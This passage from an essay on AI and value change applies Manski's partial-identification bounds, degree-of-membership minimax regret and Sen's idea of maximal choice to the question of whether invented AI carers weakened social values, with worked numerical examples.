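Kanwal and Tran allow baselines other than inaction. In some settings the baseline might be minimal intervention, but for teaching software it might be a human tutor. For an AI carer, the equivalent would be a nurse. Officials could compare the AI carer with a nurse in a trial, which is an advantage, but this would address a narrower question than a comparison with a no-AI world. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open, along with the distance measure, the budget and the cap, and say that these choices involve value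 judgments as well as facts.

They also admit that a no-intervention baseline is suitable for limiting manipulation but fails where people's preferences are already developing in harmful ways, as with discrimination or addiction. Suppose 70% of adults in the invented country think that daughters, not sons, should do the nursing, and that without AI the figure would stay at 70%. If the carers encourage families to share the work and the figure falls by 3 points a year, the ten yearly gaps add up to 165. By this rule, the change is twice as bad as the worst case in the table. A regulator who finds that absurd has to decide which changes are improvements.

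### From one figure to a range

Even a regulator who only wants to limit manipulation must choose a row of the table. The economist Charles Manski has worked for decades on problems of this kind. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines a quantity as *partially identified* if the data are compatible with more than one value of it. The data may still rule out other values, which is sometimes enough to answer a question.

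In *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, Manski and Pepper (2011) apply this approach to the long debate about whether capital punishment prevents murder. The death penalty was illegal throughout the United States in 1975, and by 1977 thirty-two states had laws permitting it. Homicides fell from 10.3 to 9.7 per 100,000 people in those states and from 8.0 to 6.9 in the others. To find the laws' effect, researchers need to know what the 1977 rate in the thirty-two states would have been without those laws.

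If the homicide rate would have stayed at 10.3 per 100,000 people without the death penalty laws, the laws prevented 0.6 homicides per 100,000. If it would have matched the other states' rate of 6.9, the laws added 2.8. If it would have fallen by 1.1 points, as it did in the other states, it would have been 9.2, and the laws added 0.5. All three estimates use the same data, and Manski and Pepper note that a reader may find none of the assumptions believable. They recall that a seemingly trivial change to one earlier model changed its estimate from eighteen lives saved by each execution to eighteen lives lost.

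At the other extreme, Manski and Pepper assume only that the missing average rates lie between 0 and 35. The effect on the national rate in 1977 could then be anything from about 20 fewer homicides per 100,000 to about 15 more. Such a range always includes zero, so the data and this assumption alone cannot show whether the laws saved lives. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, so Manski and Pepper add assumptions gradually and report what follows from each.

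A useful assumption between these extremes is what Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, call *bounded variation*. Researchers assume that the homicide rate would have changed by no more than some limit without the laws, rather than that it would have stayed the same. With a limit of 0.5, the rate without the laws would have been between 9.8 and 10.8, so the laws prevented between 0.1 and 1.1 homicides per 100,000 people. With a limit of 1, the effect could be anything from 1.6 fewer homicides to 0.4 more. The conclusion that the laws saved lives no longer holds once the limit reaches 0.6. Since the rate in the other states moved by 1.1 over the same two years, a limit below 0.6 is hard to defend.

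Researchers can also partially check such assumptions by combining them, even though they can never observe the missing figure. If one assumption implies a figure between 9.8 and 10.8 and another implies a figure between 6 and 8, at least one of them must be false.

### Two values in the invented country

The same method works for values. Suppose old surveys in the invented country show that support for caring for parents in person fell by 0 to 20 points per decade. If the last decade would have followed that pattern without AI, support would now be between 40% and 60%, and we can't tell whether AI raised or lowered it.

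A second invented value is the belief that people should write their own letters of condolence. Support fell from 80% to 62% as chatbots spread. In earlier decades it had never fallen by more than 6 points or risen by more than 2, so the no-AI figure lies between 74% and 82%, and AI lowered support by 12 to 20 points. Researchers know no more about the no-AI world here than in the first example, but AI lowered support in every version they consider possible.

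A regulator can apply the influence budget in the same way. If all the shares move in straight lines, the ten yearly gaps for condolence letters add up to between 66 and 110, so AI exceeds the budget of 50 under every baseline in the range. For the duty to parents, the sum could be as high as 82.5, or as low as zero if the baseline is the path the country actually took. The regulator could avoid choosing a baseline by raising the budget to 82.5, and the carers would then pass in every case. Lowering the budget could not make them fail in every case, because the sum could be zero.

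This method resembles the way Amartya Sen compares one person's gains with another's losses. Sen (1999) remarks that Emperor Nero surely gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. People can agree on this without an exact scale for comparing Nero's pleasure with a shopkeeper's grief, because any reasonable scale would give the same answer. Where reasonable scales would give different answers, the question stays open. The result is a partial ordering, like the ones Sen recommends for judging justice. For value change, the no-AI worlds take the place of the scales, so a verdict holds if it would be the same for every plausible no-AI world.

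Researchers who use no-AI worlds as a standard should compare values within each world before they compare ranges. Suppose they think three such worlds are possible, depending on how fast younger people would have dropped old customs.

| Pace of change without AI | Duty to parents without AI | AI's effect | Condolence letters without AI | AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | −15 | 82% | −20 |
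| Medium | 50% | −5 | 78% | −16 |
| Fast | 40% | +5 | 74% | −12 |

In each of the three worlds, AI weakened the belief about letters more than the duty, by 5, 11 or 17 points, so researchers can tell which value it weakened more even though the two ranges of effects overlap. This conclusion depends on which worlds they consider possible. In a world where the duty held at 60% while the belief about letters fell to 74%, AI would have weakened the duty more. Researchers who consider that world possible would have to explain why young people who dropped one custom so quickly would have kept the other.

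### Who sets the range

A critic can object that people will then just argue about the range instead of the figure. Dominitz and Manski explain that decision makers who leave out possible worlds may reject options that would have been best in one of them, while those who include impossible worlds may keep options they could have rejected. Dominitz and Manski had earlier advised using a "realistic" or "credible" set of possibilities. Manski once found that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible", and the two now call their earlier advice too loose to follow.

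The people who argue about AI also have a stake in the answer. If a regulator may restrict AI carers only when AI has weakened a value compared with every possible no-AI world, the carers' maker gains from each far-fetched world it can add to the list. If the maker may sell them only when they are harmless compared with every such world, a campaigner gains in the same way. The regulator should therefore decide what happens when a verdict stays open before asking either side to propose a range of worlds.

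A range that everyone accepts may be too wide to support a verdict. If we assume only that the share of adults who hold a belief lies between 0% and 100%, AI's effect on the belief about letters could be anything from −38 to +62 percentage points. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes such worst-case ranges as often uninteresting in practice because they so often include zero. The statistician William Cochran used the idea in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, but gave it up because the results were so conservative.

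This objection is serious, but researchers can reduce its force by reporting how far the range would have to stretch before a verdict failed. Both sides then know what they are arguing about, even if they never agree where the range ends. For condolence letters, AI lowered support unless the no-AI figure would have been 62% or less. That would take a fall of at least 18 points in ten years without AI, three times the largest on record. A company can still dispute the verdict, but it has to give a reason why this decade was exceptional, such as a war or a pandemic that changed how people mourn. The claim that AI weakened the duty to parents fails if support for that duty would have fallen 15 points anyway, and it fell further than that in some earlier decades.

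Dominitz and Manski propose another remedy, which is to drop the sharp line between worlds that are considered and worlds that are ruled out. Decision makers would give each possible world a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, depending on how seriously they take it. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1, so decision makers can take one world less seriously without taking another more seriously.

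Officials can then use these degrees of membership in a method called *minimax regret*. An option's regret in a given world is how much worse it does there than the best option would. Officials multiply each regret by the world's degree of membership, find the largest result for each option, and choose the option whose largest result is smallest.

Suppose the government of the invented country must either restrict the carers or leave them alone. If the no-AI figure for the duty to parents is 60%, restricting them is right, and leaving them alone has a regret of 12. If the figure is 40%, the carers have been helping to preserve the duty, and restricting them has a regret of 8. If both worlds have full membership, the government should restrict the carers, because 8 is less than 12. If officials doubt that support would have held at 60% and give that world a membership of 0.5, the regret of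 leaving the carers alone falls from 12 to 6. That is less than 8, so they should leave the carers alone.

The choice switches at a membership of two thirds. This is an improvement because officials no longer have to declare the 60% world possible or impossible, and an unlikely world loses influence gradually. But no survey can show whether the 60% world's membership should be 0.6 or 0.7, so the dispute shifts from the range to these numbers. Dominitz and Manski say that researchers still need to find out whether decision makers would find the method useful.

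### Choosing while the question stays open

Some verdicts will stay open however carefully people set the range, and governments will still have to act. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, argues that people can make a reasoned choice even when they can't fill a gap in their information, such as the missing figure for the duty to parents.

Sen uses Buridan's ass to illustrate the practical problem. The ass starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better. One stack was very likely larger, but the ass did not need to know which, since either was better than starving. Sen calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other, and *maximal* if no other option is better. People who cannot find an optimal option can still reasonably choose a maximal one.

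In the invented country, officials who do not know whether the carers weakened or preserved the duty to parents cannot use that duty to decide between restricting the carers and leaving them alone. They can still reject options such as banning the carers without hiring any nurses, which is worse than both by the standard of every no-AI world they consider possible.

Inaction always passes under the rule by Carroll and colleagues, but Sen's rule gives it no special standing. The difference matters most once a technology has spread. Before anyone buys a carer, a government that waits loses some benefits but can change its mind later, so a preference for inaction is reasonable when the effects are this uncertain. After ten years, when families depend on the carers, switching them off would leave old people alone at night. Inaction then means leaving the carers on, and officials have to defend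 that choice against the alternatives as they would any other.
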